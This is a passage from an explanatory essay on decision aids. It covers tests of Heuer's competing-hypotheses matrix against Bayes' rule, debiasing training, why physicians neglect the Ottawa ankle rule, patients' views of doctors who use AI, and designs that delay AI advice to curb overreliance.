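| The manager used to run an army laboratory | 0.4 (I) | 0.8 | 0.3 (I) |
| **Marks against** | 3 | 1 | 2 |
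| **Bayes' rule, equal starting chances** | 46% | 20% | 34% |
| **Bayes' rule, starting from 70%, 10% and 20%** | 78% | 5% | 17% |

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability from evidence. It multiplies each hypothesis's probability before the evidence by the chance of each piece of evidence under that hypothesis, assuming that the pieces are independent of one another. It then divides each result by the total for all the hypotheses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the hypotheses start out equally probable, they can be compared by multiplying the five chances, which gives 0.052 for pesticides, 0.039 for a bluff and 0.023 for nerve agents.

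The two methods put the hypotheses in opposite orders. The count gives every mark equal weight, but the missing filters are 18 times as likely at a pesticide plant as at a nerve-agent plant, while each of the three marks against pesticides concerns evidence only twice as likely at a nerve-agent plant. Together, those three favor nerve agents by a factor of 8, which is less than the factor of 18 favoring pesticides. Heuer's method allows a double mark for strong inconsistency. Using a double mark for the missing filters ties nerve agents with the bluff but still leaves pesticides last.

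The count also leaves out what the analyst knew at the start. If seven in ten such plants make pesticides, Bayes' rule raises the probability of that hypothesis to 78 percent, but the marks do not change. The two methods are guaranteed to agree only if the hypotheses start out equally likely, every mark carries the same weight, and every consistent entry has the same probability.

Heuer called the ranking rough and suggested that analysts might sometimes enter a probability in each cell instead of a mark. An analyst who did so would have the table above and would only need to multiply down the columns, but Heuer still instructs analysts to rank the hypotheses by looking at the minuses.

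### Officials who had never heard of a test

In September 2009 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, held a workshop on whether behavioral methods work in real intelligence operations. The workshop summary, *Field Evaluation in the Intelligence and Counterintelligence Context* (2010), records that Neil Thomason of the University of Melbourne had found six papers on Heuer's method from several decades. Researchers had produced many hundreds on eyewitness identification over the same period. Thomason said Heuer's method had reached "a cult-like status" without anyone showing that it worked.

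David Mandel, a psychologist who studies intelligence analysis, described explaining his research to a military research board. Its members used the method, but the idea of studying whether it worked was new to them. They were not hostile, and once the organization's leaders understood his proposal, they funded it generously. Arkes, who was in the audience, said that many staff of executive agencies have no scientific background, so researchers still have to convince them that a tested recommendation is better than their own intuition or an anecdote.

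Paul Lehner of MITRE, a research organization that works for the government, thought ignorance was only part of the explanation. His team had checked afterward how accurate a kind of information that analysts routinely use had been, and found that items labeled as less reliable had been substantially more accurate. The study was small and easy to repeat. But its sponsor changed jobs, and the new sponsor sent the study for review to the organization that had produced the information. The expert there never replied, and the study was never published. Lehner had seen much the same thing happen three times in six years, although everyone involved was trying to do the right thing.

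He also described how a new method becomes established. Agencies adopt it because they need something, and it is bound to work out well sometimes. Those occasions give its users faith in it, which is a form of the confirmation bias that agencies adopted this tool to reduce.

### A trial with fifty analysts

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested the method in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*. They randomly divided 50 analysts at a British intelligence organization into two groups. One group learned the method in half a day and used it on a puzzle. The other worked on the same puzzle however they liked and took the training afterwards. Most of the analysts were new to the job, and their average experience was 14 months.

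The puzzle concerned a captured man from a region with four invented tribes. The Acanda made up 5 percent of the population, the Bango 20, the Conda 30 and the Dengo 45. Analysts read how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe, such as speaking a certain language, and which of these the man had. By Bayes' rule, the probability that he was a Conda was 46 percent, a Dengo 31, a Bango 15 and an Acanda 8.

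Thirty-six percent of the trained analysts chose the Conda, compared with 33 percent of the others. Picking a tribe at random would give 25 percent.

The training changed how people worked. Twenty of the 25 trained analysts considered which evidence best separated the tribes, compared with eight of the untrained analysts, and 15 checked how far their conclusion depended on their assumptions, compared with one. But only three trained analysts used the sizes of the tribes, compared with 13 of the untrained. That omission is serious in this puzzle, because someone who weighed all 12 characteristics perfectly but ignored tribe size would have chosen the Acanda, the smallest tribe, by 36 percent to 33 for the Conda.

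Counting inconsistencies also leaves three of the four tribes tied. If an analyst marks a characteristic as inconsistent with a tribe whenever fewer than half of its members would match the man on it, the Acanda, Bango and Conda each get five marks and the Dengo get seven. Doubling the marks for the rarest matches raises those totals to seven and nine. This may help explain why 20 of the 25 trained analysts ended with ties, compared with three of the 16 untrained analysts who ranked all four tribes.

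Most of the trained analysts didn't follow the ranking rule. Five relied only on inconsistent evidence, and 19 added up evidence on both sides, which Dhami and colleagues consider the better strategy because it uses all the evidence. The trial is therefore a fair test of training in the method but a weak test of the rule itself. Nine of the trained analysts also reached final conclusions that didn't match their own matrices. None of the 16 untrained analysts whose reasoning the team could check did this.

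Only one trained analyst applied the ratings consistently from one piece of evidence to the next. Small differences in rating can decide the result. Suppose three analysts agree that five pieces of evidence count mildly against hypothesis A and that three count somewhat more heavily against hypothesis B. The first analyst gives all three a double mark, so A wins with 5 marks against it to B's 6. The second gives only two of them a double mark, and the hypotheses tie. The third gives double marks only to overwhelming evidence, so B wins with 3 marks against it to A's 5.

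The same team had already published, in 2018, an analysis of the probabilities that the 50 analysts gave at the end. The trained analysts' probabilities were off by 26 percentage points on average and the untrained analysts' by 21, a difference that could be due to chance. Since the man belonged to exactly one tribe, each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100 percent, but the average total was 177 percent for the trained analysts and 154 percent for the untrained. The trained analysts were much better at judging which characteristics were useful. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with a statistical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the untrained analysts. But analysts who judged usefulness well did not give more accurate probabilities than those who judged it poorly.

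The method may have had little bias to remove. Only four of the untrained analysts relied on supporting evidence alone, and 14 drew a matrix like Heuer's without being told to. Similarly, in a 2008 study by Lehner and colleagues with 24 participants, the method reduced confirmation bias in people without experience of analysis but not in experienced people, who had shown less of it to begin with. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues describe a 2020 trial in which 191 law students investigated a suspect. Both those trained in the method and those who had only read about cognitive bias asked more questions that could clear the suspect than incriminate him. Only about a third of the trained group reported using the matrix.

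### What proponents reply

Heuer's chapter on the method answers some of the criticism in advance. He writes that analysts, not the matrix, must make the decision, and that if they disagree with the result, they have probably left out something that influences them and should add it. On this view, the matrix is useful because it makes people spend time on explanations they would have dismissed and leaves a record that a colleague can check. That is a reasonable defense, but it is less help to an agency that expects more accurate conclusions. Heuer's advice also allows an analyst to keep adding rows until the matrix supports the hypothesis they already favored.

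Another reply is that real problems don't come with four hypotheses and exact percentages. Dhami and colleagues answer that a method which fails on an easy problem is unlikely to help on a harder, less clear one. They may be right about weighing evidence, but the puzzle named all the tribes, so it could not test whether people benefit from Heuer's first step, thinking of possible explanations. In the Iraq case, analysts held their theory so firmly that they discounted evidence against it, whereas nobody in the trial started with a theory about the captured man.

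Randolph Pherson, who wrote a book on these techniques with Heuer, told the 2009 workshop that Heuer thought them of little use without proof that they work, and had pressed for field tests. According to the National Research Council, Thomason replied that nobody had seriously evaluated the method despite Heuer's urging. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (2026), Otzipka and Volbert still described the evidence that it reduces bias as limited. They were considering the method for expert witnesses, who tend to favor the side that hired them.

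### New software

Software could take over some of the work. In *GroundWork* (2026), a language model maps how the claims and evidence in a collection of documents relate. In one example, an analyst writes two rival five-year forecasts and checks both against the documents. The developers evaluated the program through worked examples and experts' comments, which can show that it meets a need but not that its users judge more accurately. *Before the Action* (2026), a test of how well language models come up with hypotheses, includes Heuer's matrix in a set of analytic skills for the models. *Analytic Abduction* (2026) addresses the gap shown by the chemical plant example. It notes that Heuer's method leaves analysts to judge unaided how to combine the evidence and when to commit to a hypothesis, and it proposes explicit rules for both, including a threshold for committing.

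### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Agencies could also correct analysts' answers without changing how the analysts work. Mandel's team did this by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to the nearest set that adds up to 100 percent. For example, estimates of 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent for the four tribes, which total 120, become 15, 25, 35 and 25. This correction cut the average error from 23 percentage points to 15 and removed nearly all of the difference between the trained and untrained groups. Averaging the corrected figures of all 50 analysts cut the error to 9 points. Most of the gain from averaging came with the first two or three analysts.

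These gains look larger than they are. Someone who wrote 25 percent for every tribe without reading the evidence would have been off by about 13 points, less than the typical analyst even after the correction. Averaging also pulls estimates toward the middle, and it reduced the error of randomly generated answers about as much as it did the analysts'. But averaging more analysts brought the order of the tribes steadily closer to the right one, which did not happen with random answers, so the group did know something that its members separately did not.

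The correction only requires analysts to state a number. Averaging takes two or three people's time on one question, which is a lot for a busy office, though agencies already have colleagues review one another's drafts.

Applying Bayes' rule themselves demands more of analysts. A CIA research group worked on this from 1967 to 1979. In 1969 five analysts estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would attack China's nuclear facilities, once by judgment and once by stating how likely various events would be if an attack were coming, from which the formula calculated the chance of an attack. For four of them, the formula gave the right answer, that no attack was coming, sooner than their own judgment did. For the fifth, the formula still gave 75 percent at the end of September, when the analyst's own estimate had fallen almost to zero. Charles Twardy, who described the work at the 2009 workshop,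 saw this as a reason to run experiments, since nobody can predict what analysts will do with a method.

### The price of training

Analysts have to fill in a matrix for every question. Four hypotheses and 12 pieces of evidence require 48 ratings, and each additional hypothesis requires 12 more. Training people to resist the bias takes time only once. The single-session training in *Debiasing Decisions*, funded by the US intelligence community's research agency, took about 30 minutes as a video and about an hour as a computer game. The table gives the reduction in bias in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

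| Biases tested | Game, at once | Game, later | Video, at once | Video, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias (8 weeks later) | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Confirmation bias and two others, combined (8 weeks later) | 1.68 | 1.11 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Anchoring and two others, combined (12 weeks later) | 1.74 | 1.16 | 1.75 | 1.07 |

For confirmation bias, the game's effect fell by nearly half in eight weeks, and the video's effect was small by then. Every participant either played the game or watched the video, so some of the improvement may come from taking a similar test twice. The participants were volunteers in Pittsburgh, and answering test questions is quite different from writing an intelligence assessment. A game is expensive to produce, though each additional player costs very little.

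Some evidence now comes from professionals. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested a 40-minute session on 71 people who assess risks such as floods and terrorism for a European government, and on 118 master's students. The session explained the biases and had participants work through a business case based on the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Confirmation bias fell by a similar amount in both groups. The analysts had less of it from the start, even on questions outside their field, but after the session they still gave the biased answer on more than a third of the questions. This study had no untrained group either.

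Forecasting tournaments provide a stricter test of training, because researchers can check people's predictions against what happens. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports on four years of tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored. A training module that took less than an hour improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent compared with a control group. This gain is modest, but nobody has shown that the matrix used in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses improves accuracy at all.

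## Diagnostic aids for physicians: why they go unused

The Ottawa Ankle Rule is a short checklist for deciding who needs an X-ray after an ankle injury. Unlike Heuer's matrix, it has good evidence behind it, including tests on thousands of patients, yet many physicians who know the rule do not use it. Arkes and his colleagues ran a series of experiments on why people turn down such aids.

### The Ottawa Ankle Rule

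Most people who come to hospital with a twisted ankle have not broken a bone, and the rule is meant to spare them an X-ray. The physician presses on the back edge and tip of the bony knob on each side of the ankle, asks whether the patient could bear weight right after the injury, and has the patient try to take four steps. Only patients who are tender at one of these places or cannot bear weight need an X-ray.

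The Ottawa ankle rule can miss a fracture or send someone with a sprain for an X-ray. Its sensitivity is the share of fractures it catches, and its specificity is the share of patients without a fracture whom it clears. *Diagnostic accuracy of the Ottawa ankle rule to exclude fractures* (Gomes, Chau and colleagues, 2022) pooled 15 studies of 8,560 adults and put sensitivity at 91 percent and specificity at 25 percent. Two earlier reviews had put sensitivity in adults at 97 and 99 percent. Three of the 15 studies seem to account for the lower figure.

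Suppose that 150 of every 1,000 patients have a fracture, about the share in several of these studies. One of the earlier reviews gave a sensitivity of 97.3 percent and a specificity of 36.6 percent. At those rates, 315 patients go without an X-ray, and 4 of them have a fracture. At the newer rates, 226 go without, and about 14 of them (6 percent) have a fracture. Walling's *Ottawa Rules Simplify the Management of Ankle Injuries* summarizes a more favorable estimate, in which fewer than 2 percent of cleared patients have a fracture and hospitals take 30 to 40 percent fewer X-rays.

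A physician today could therefore reasonably doubt the rule. Physicians around 2000 had less reason to, because the rule caught at least 98 percent of fractures in the 1990s studies for which Gomes and colleagues list results.

### Awareness and use

In 2001 Graham and colleagues published a survey of emergency physicians in five countries. Sieck and Arkes report that 96 percent of the 227 Americans surveyed knew the rule, but only 31 percent said they used it always or most of the time, and 67 percent said they used it sometimes or never. Actual use may have been lower, because the physicians were describing their own behavior.

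Kharel, Zadro and colleagues (2023) collected figures for several countries in *Awareness and use of five imaging decision rules for musculoskeletal injuries*. The Canadian figures are medians of three studies, and the others each come from a single survey.

| Country | Knew the rule | Used it always or most of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 99% | 82% |
| Britain | 91% | 73% |
| United States | 96% | 31% |
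| France | 69% | 31% |
| Spain | 21% | 9% |

British physicians were slightly less likely than Americans to know the rule and more than twice as likely to use it. Neither ignorance of the rule nor a weakness physicians probably share everywhere, such as too much faith in their own judgment, can explain that difference. Gomes and colleagues mention easy access to X-rays and fear of lawsuits as possible reasons. But only 17 percent of the physicians in Graham's survey said decision rules made a lawsuit more likely, 15 percent found them too simple, and 7 percent thought they took too long.

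Some physicians also hold rules to a standard that their own judgment probably doesn't meet. In a 1998 survey, 52 percent of emergency physicians said they would use a rule only if it never missed an injury.

The gap between knowing the rule and using it persists. Alharbi and Al Musaad (2026), in *Management of Ankle Sprains in Urgent Care*, surveyed 74 physicians in Riyadh, most of them family doctors early in their careers. Ninety-six percent knew the rule, but only 36 percent always applied it and another 34 percent often did. Only 57 percent picked tenderness on the outer side of the ankle as a criterion, though the form may have led people to tick a single answer, which would understate their knowledge. The barrier they named most often was lack of time.

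### An equation that people ignored

Sieck and Arkes describe a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Robyn Dawes and Caryn Christensen in which participants guessed which of three baseball players had won the most valuable player award in each of 19 years. The researchers told them that always choosing the player whose team finished highest would be right about 75 percent of the time. People who knew more about baseball relied on this rule less and got fewer answers right, but they were more confident. Because this is only a correlation, Sieck and Arkes tried to change people's confidence directly and see whether their use of an aid changed too.

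Their participants played a new lawyer who had to guess whether prospective jurors thought a terminally ill patient should be allowed to end his or her life. The jurors were real people who had answered a US survey in 1993. Participants saw five facts about each one:

- age (A)
- party, from 0 for a strong Democrat to 6 for a strong Republican (P)
- alcohol, 1 for a drinker and 2 for an abstainer (C)
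- attendance at religious services, from 0 for never to 8 for several times a week (R)
- view of sex before marriage, from 1 for always wrong to 4 for not wrong at all (S)

They could also click a button to see the prediction of an equation:

Y = 0.31 − 0.02A − 0.26P − 0.37C + 0.21R + 0.63S + 0.30PC − 0.27CR

probability of a yes = e^Y / (1 + e^Y)

For a 40-year-old drinker with a party score of 2 and an attendance score of 2, who sees nothing wrong with sex before marriage, Y is 1.62 and the probability of a yes is 83 percent. For a 70-year-old abstainer with a party score of 5 and an attendance score of 7, who thinks it is always wrong, the probability is 14 percent. Few people could calculate this in their heads, but participants only had to click.

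The equation was right 77 percent of the time for the people whose answers the researchers had used to build it, and participants knew this figure. On new cases it was right 74 percent of the time. In the first experiment, with 114 students, those without access to the equation got 61 or 62 percent right. Those with access got only 65 percent right, because they looked at the equation for well under half of the jurors and often overruled it.

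When students who had received no feedback disagreed with the equation on a yes-or-no question, they were right about 24 percent of the time and the equation was right the rest of the time. Afterwards, they thought they had been right in 61 percent of these disagreements.

In three experiments, the researchers tried four kinds of feedback during a practice round. Overconfidence here is a person's average stated confidence minus their percentage of correct answers.

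| Feedback in the practice round | Overconfidence in the test | Looked at the equation without this feedback | Looked at the equation with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer after each juror | No significant change | 43% of cases | 30% (may be chance) |
| Prompts to check how often they were right when they disagreed with the equation | No significant change | 28% | 44% |
| Graphs of their confidence and their accuracy | No significant change | 33% | 38% (may be chance) |
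| Similar graphs, then questions about them to answer from memory | Fell from 10 points to 6 | 48% | 68% |

The last method, tested on 75 students, had people recall their average confidence and percentage correct, then say how much they should adjust their confidence. In the test that followed, their answers matched the equation's 87 percent of the time and were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 78 and 64 percent in the control group.

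Sieck and Arkes take this as evidence that overconfidence causes people to neglect aids. They are probably right, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Both groups were 74 percent confident during the test, and overconfidence fell because people who followed the equation were right more often. The evidence that the feedback itself lowers confidence comes from a small separate check without the equation, in which confidence fell from 75 to 71 percent. Even after the feedback, people believed they had been right in 54 percent of their disagreements with the equation, when they had been right in about 20 percent.

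The prompts in the second experiment made people look at the equation more, without a measurable drop in their confidence. The prompts had encouraged people to look at it often during practice, and Sieck and Arkes suggest that this familiarity made it more acceptable. They also suspect that raising people's trust in an equation may be more practical than lowering their trust in themselves.

The participants were mostly students guessing strangers' opinions for course credit or $10, while an emergency physician has far more training and more to lose. But higher stakes may not make physicians more likely to use an aid. In Arkes's 1986 research, people who were more motivated to do well used the decision rule less, presumably because they put the extra effort into their own judgment.

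Ignoring the aid also preserves the overconfidence that led people to ignore it, because they never see the cases in which the equation was right and they were wrong. It took a quiz and 60 practice cases with known answers to break this cycle. Physicians rarely get similar feedback, since a patient whose fracture they missed may well go to a different hospital.

### What patients think of a physician who asks a computer

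Even physicians who are modest about their own judgment may worry about how consulting a computer looks. Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2007), in *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid*, found some basis for this worry in four experiments. Students read a scenario in which they were a patient with a possible ankle fracture or a possible blood clot in a deep vein. Their physician used no aid, an unspecified computer aid, or one from a prestigious medical center. The researchers repeated the ankle experiment with 74 patients in a clinic waiting room. They also had 131 third- and fourth-year medical students read about a physician who used no aid, followed one, or overruled one by treating the patient more or less aggressively.

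In every experiment, participants gave the highest rating for diagnostic ability to the physician who used no aid. This held even when the aid came from a prestigious source or the participants had medical training. O'Reilly (2013), in *Patient respect drops when doctors diagnose with computer*, puts the drop in ratings at about 10 percent.

Patients seem to object to physicians getting help from a computer, rather than to their getting help at all. Shaffer, Probst and colleagues (2013), in *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?*, compared ratings of a physician who decided alone, one who used a computer aid and one who asked an expert colleague. The physician who decided alone got significantly better ratings than the one who used the computer, but not significantly better ratings than the one who asked a colleague. In a further experiment,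 people who believed they controlled their own health were more negative about care that involved an aid. Attitudes to statistics made no difference to the ratings, although they had predicted who used the equation in two of Sieck and Arkes's experiments.

The wording of the scenarios may have exaggerated the penalty. In *CDS Tools and Patient Satisfaction* (Schaeffer, 2013), the surgeon and company founder Dan Riskin objects that the word "aid" makes the physician sound incapable of routine work. Jonathan Teich, a physician who worked for the publisher Elsevier, says the physicians in the scenarios made a show of asking the computer what to do. He adds that in a similar experiment with real patients, physicians were rated lower on diagnostic ability but not on professionalism or overall satisfaction. Arkes suggests in the same article that physicians could describe the aid as a tool like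 an X-ray, or as a second opinion.

The lower rating may also be a fair answer to the question. Someone who sees a physician consult a computer learns that the physician wasn't sure, and could reasonably think a little less of that physician's unaided skill. But a patient has more reason to care whether the diagnosis is right, and a physician with a good aid may diagnose more accurately than a more skilled one without it.

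People do not seem to judge physicians as less competent for not consulting an available diagnostic aid. In *Effect of Having, but Not Consulting, a Computerized Diagnostic Aid* (2021), half the participants read that a physician had an aid available and never consulted it, and the other half read nothing about an aid. The two groups' ratings of the physician's competence did not differ significantly, whether the outcome was good or bad.

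### A filmed malpractice trial

Fear of lawsuits could make physicians either less or more likely to use a diagnostic aid, since a jury might see its use as a sign of weakness or of care. Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2008), in *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid*, sent a DVD of a realistic malpractice trial to a national sample of American adults eligible for jury service. They sent out 1,000 discs and got usable answers from 655 people, each of whom saw one of eight versions, according to their earlier conference report on the project, *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* (2006).

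The case concerned possible appendicitis. In some versions the physician used the Alvarado score, which adds up points for signs of the disease. The patient's symptoms were worth either 4 points, which did not fit appendicitis, or 7, which made it probable. The physician acted either in line with the symptoms or against them, and the patient suffered the same harm in every version.

Jurors sided more often with a physician who had operated when there were many symptoms or held back when there were few. Whether the physician had used the aid had no influence on the verdict. The aid did matter to the jurors who found against the physician. They wanted harsher punishment for one who had used the aid and defied it than for one who had followed it. (The conference report also had jurors finding more often against a physician who ignored a high score. The published paper describes no such effect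 of the aid on verdicts.)

*Physician evaluation following medical errors* (2006) describes experiments in which students read about diagnoses that went well or badly. The students gave physicians who had used an aid less credit for a good outcome and less blame for a bad one. The reduction in blame applied to physicians who followed the aid's advice, and those who defied it were blamed about as much as those who had used no aid.

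These results should reassure physicians who fear that using an aid will lose them a lawsuit. But the jurors watched at home and decided alone, while a real jury argues about the case and knows that its verdict will cost someone money. The results also give physicians a reason not to consult an aid, because those who consult one and disagree with it risk a harsher punishment. Physicians who do consult one have a reason to follow it even when they think it is wrong, which encourages overreliance.

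### Who pays and who benefits

Most of the aids in earlier sections help the person who answers the extra questions make a better decision. A diagnostic aid gives the patient a more accurate diagnosis, but the physician does the extra work and risks looking less capable. The Ottawa rule, for example, gives the patient a shorter visit and less radiation and saves the hospital money, but the physician who skips the X-ray gets the complaint if there turns out to be a fracture.

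In Arkes's terms, this makes non-use partly an error of strategy, though from the physician's point of view it may not be an error at all. The remedy would be to change physicians' incentives. Rewarding accuracy alone may not be enough, since people may respond as they did in the 1986 study, by relying more on their own judgment. A hospital might do better to reward physicians for using the aid, or to protect those who follow it in good faith.

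### Physicians who say they use AI

The early experiments were done when few patients had used anything like a diagnostic program themselves. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether the penalty still exists. In January 2025 they showed 1,276 American adults advertisements for fictional family doctors. The advertisements differed only in what they said about AI, and participants rated the doctors from 1 to 5.

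| The advertisement mentioned | Competence | Trustworthiness | Empathy | Willingness to make an appointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 3.85 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 3.61 |
| AI for administration | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| AI for diagnosis | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.82 | 3.16 |
| AI for treatment | 3.58 | 3.61 | 3.72 | 3.15 |

All the differences from the top row are statistically significant but fairly small. Even using AI for paperwork lowered ratings of doctors' competence, though competence has little to do with paperwork. The three AI groups did not differ significantly from one another, so people seem to have reacted more to the mention of AI than to what it did.

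Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, repeated the test in November 2025 with 1,030 American adults. The advertisements said the doctor either used AI for diagnosis and treatment or never did. Participants thought doctors who used AI were less warm and less competent, and were less willing to book with them or follow their treatment plans. They would also travel less far, pay less and wait fewer days for an appointment. The doctor's age, sex and race made little difference.

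The penalty was larger among participants under 45, so it may not fade as people who grew up with such tools replace those who did not. Reis and colleagues had not planned this analysis and treat it with caution. They chose "never uses AI" as the comparison to get a clear baseline, but some participants may have taken it as a selling point, which would widen the gap.

Survey results are consistent with the experiments. In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, 63 percent of 524 American adults most trusted a physician who diagnosed a complex case from expertise alone. Twenty-seven percent preferred a physician who decided first and then asked AI for a second opinion, and 8 percent preferred AI to go first. Four in five were very or extremely concerned that future physicians might rely on AI too heavily, so part of the penalty may reflect a reasonable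 fear.

People may be more forgiving when a doctor they know uses AI. Most participants in the focus groups of *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* said it would not change their opinion of their own physician, and many saw it as a sign of keeping up to date. They may have answered more generously than they would act. But a patient of ten years has much more to judge a doctor by than someone reading a stranger's advertisement. The penalty for using AI has clearly persisted for strangers in hypothetical choices, and these studies do not measure whether real patients leave.

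### Getting a rule into use

Hospitals have had some success introducing diagnostic aids without changing physicians' opinions of their own judgment. In *Multicentre trial to introduce the Ottawa ankle rules for use of radiography*, researchers taught the rules to more than 200 physicians at eight Canadian hospitals and compared the 12 months before with the 12 months after, covering 12,777 patients. Ankle X-rays fell significantly at all eight hospitals.

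Kharel and colleagues describe one program that combined special X-ray request forms, reminders and feedback on past records, and had radiographers act as gatekeepers for requests. Physicians documented their use of the rule more often and ordered fewer X-rays. Such a form prompts physicians as they order, and patients need not see anyone consult a computer. Gatekeeping goes further than a decision aid because it lets radiographers question the physician's decision.

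Requiring physicians to use a diagnostic aid works only while the requirement lasts. Sieck and Arkes describe an equation for spotting heart disease in emergency patients. Researchers had introduced it because hospitals were admitting a quarter of a million people a year to coronary care who didn't have heart disease. Its predictions were very accurate while physicians had to use it, but when the same emergency room made it optional, they used it for 2.8 percent of patients. The effects of milder methods may last longer. In another study that Kharel and colleagues cite, posters alone kept X-ray requests down after the main campaign had ended.

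## AI advice that waits for the user's own judgment

Physicians who ignore the Ottawa rule trust their own judgment too much. AI advisers can cause the opposite mistake, overreliance, in which people follow wrong advice. An answer shown beside the case is hard to ignore, so some designers withhold it until the user has thought about the case.

### How advice becomes an anchor

Suppose a pathologist looks at a piece of tissue and judges that 40 percent of the cells are tumor cells. A program then shows an estimate of 20 percent, and the pathologist settles on 30. Researchers measure the pull of the advice as

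weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

which here is (30 − 40) / (20 − 40), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it. According to Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, people usually move about 30 percent of the way toward advice, but general practitioners in one study moved 54 percent of the way toward an AI system's estimate of cancer risk.

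Moving toward advice is not a bias in itself, because the program's estimate, like the three-year payment on a card statement, contains real information. The estimate becomes a harmful anchor when it is poor and people still move toward it.

What Arkes calls errors of association and errors of strategy can both produce this pull toward the AI's figure. A pathologist who sees "20 percent" before looking closely may notice mainly the healthy cells, which is an error of association. A tired pathologist may accept the figure to avoid the work of estimating, which is an error of strategy. Having the pathologist estimate first could help with both, because the pathologist examines the tissue before seeing the figure and has already done the work that accepting it would save.

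Wrong advice can greatly reduce accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

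Distrusting AI advice only partly protects users from following it when it is wrong. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. By contrast, 223 dermatologists in a 2025 study relied little on AI advice, regardless of its quality.

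Experience may help people tell good advice from bad. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* reports scores for two errors in diagnosing ear infections, following wrong advice and keeping one's own wrong answer when the advice is right. A score above 1 means that the error prevails. Medical students scored 1.4 for the first error and 1.1 for the second, while physicians with at least 11 years of experience scored 0.9 and 0.68.

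### Twenty-eight pathology experts

Rosbach's team tested a real AI system, with its real mistakes, on 25 pathologists, two residents and one other pathology staff member. They estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. The percentage matters because a genetic test needs enough tumor DNA to work. Direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25 percent tumor cells, so a pathologist who overestimates the percentage may send off a sample that gives a falsely reassuring result.

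Participants first estimated all 20 images alone. Two weeks later they estimated them again with the program's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The program was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

The advice reduced the typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The results were less favorable on the clinically important question of whether a sample is above or below 25 percent. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the expert switched to the program's side of that threshold, which corrected a mistake in 29 cases and overturned a correct judgment in 38.

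Rosbach and colleagues report that wrong advice from the program overturned an expert's correct judgment in 38 of 560 cases, an automation bias rate of 7 percent. But the 560 include cases in which the program was right or the expert was already wrong, so the chance that wrong advice overturns a correct judgment must be higher than 7 percent. However, nobody repeated the task without the program, so some of the switches may be ordinary variation. An expert might estimate 27 percent one week and 23 percent two weeks later, and so cross the cutoff without any advice.

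Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, with 19 in 280 estimates both with and without a countdown. But the estimates in those cases were less accurate under the countdown, with an average error of 27.8 points compared with 19.4 without it. The experts also relied more on the program when rushed. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the weight on the program's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under time pressure, while the weight on their own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. More experienced participants relied on the program less. People in a hurry may therefore most need a design that makes them stop and think, though they may also have the least time for it.

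### Ways of holding the advice back

Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing function" for a step that makes users think before they continue. The table shows the main versions, including two in which the program responds to the user's answer.

| Design | Before the advice | Then | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge first | The user studies the case and records an answer | The program shows its advice | The user keeps or changes the answer |
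| Delay | The user studies the case for a fixed time | The program shows its advice | The user answers |
| On request | The user studies the case | The program shows its advice only if the user clicks a button | The user answers |
| Second opinion | The user records an answer | The program gives its own answer and compares the two | The user keeps or changes the answer |
| Counterargument | The user records an answer | The program gives reasons why that answer may be wrong | The user keeps or changes the answer |

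The experiment that began this line of work used the first three designs. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed pictures of meals to 199 people recruited online. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavor but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and explained it, but on a quarter of the meals it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate. Some participants saw the suggestion at once, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click to see it. Results did not differ significantly among the three delaying designs, so the table combines them.

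| Outcome | No AI | Advice at once | Advice held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the wrong ingredient that the AI suggested | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made the best swap, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Holding the advice back reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Over all the meals, holding it back made no difference. When the AI was right, about 72 percent of people who saw the advice at once found the right ingredient, compared with about 67 percent of those who had to wait or ask for it. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so this small loss probably cancelled most of the gain from reduced overreliance.

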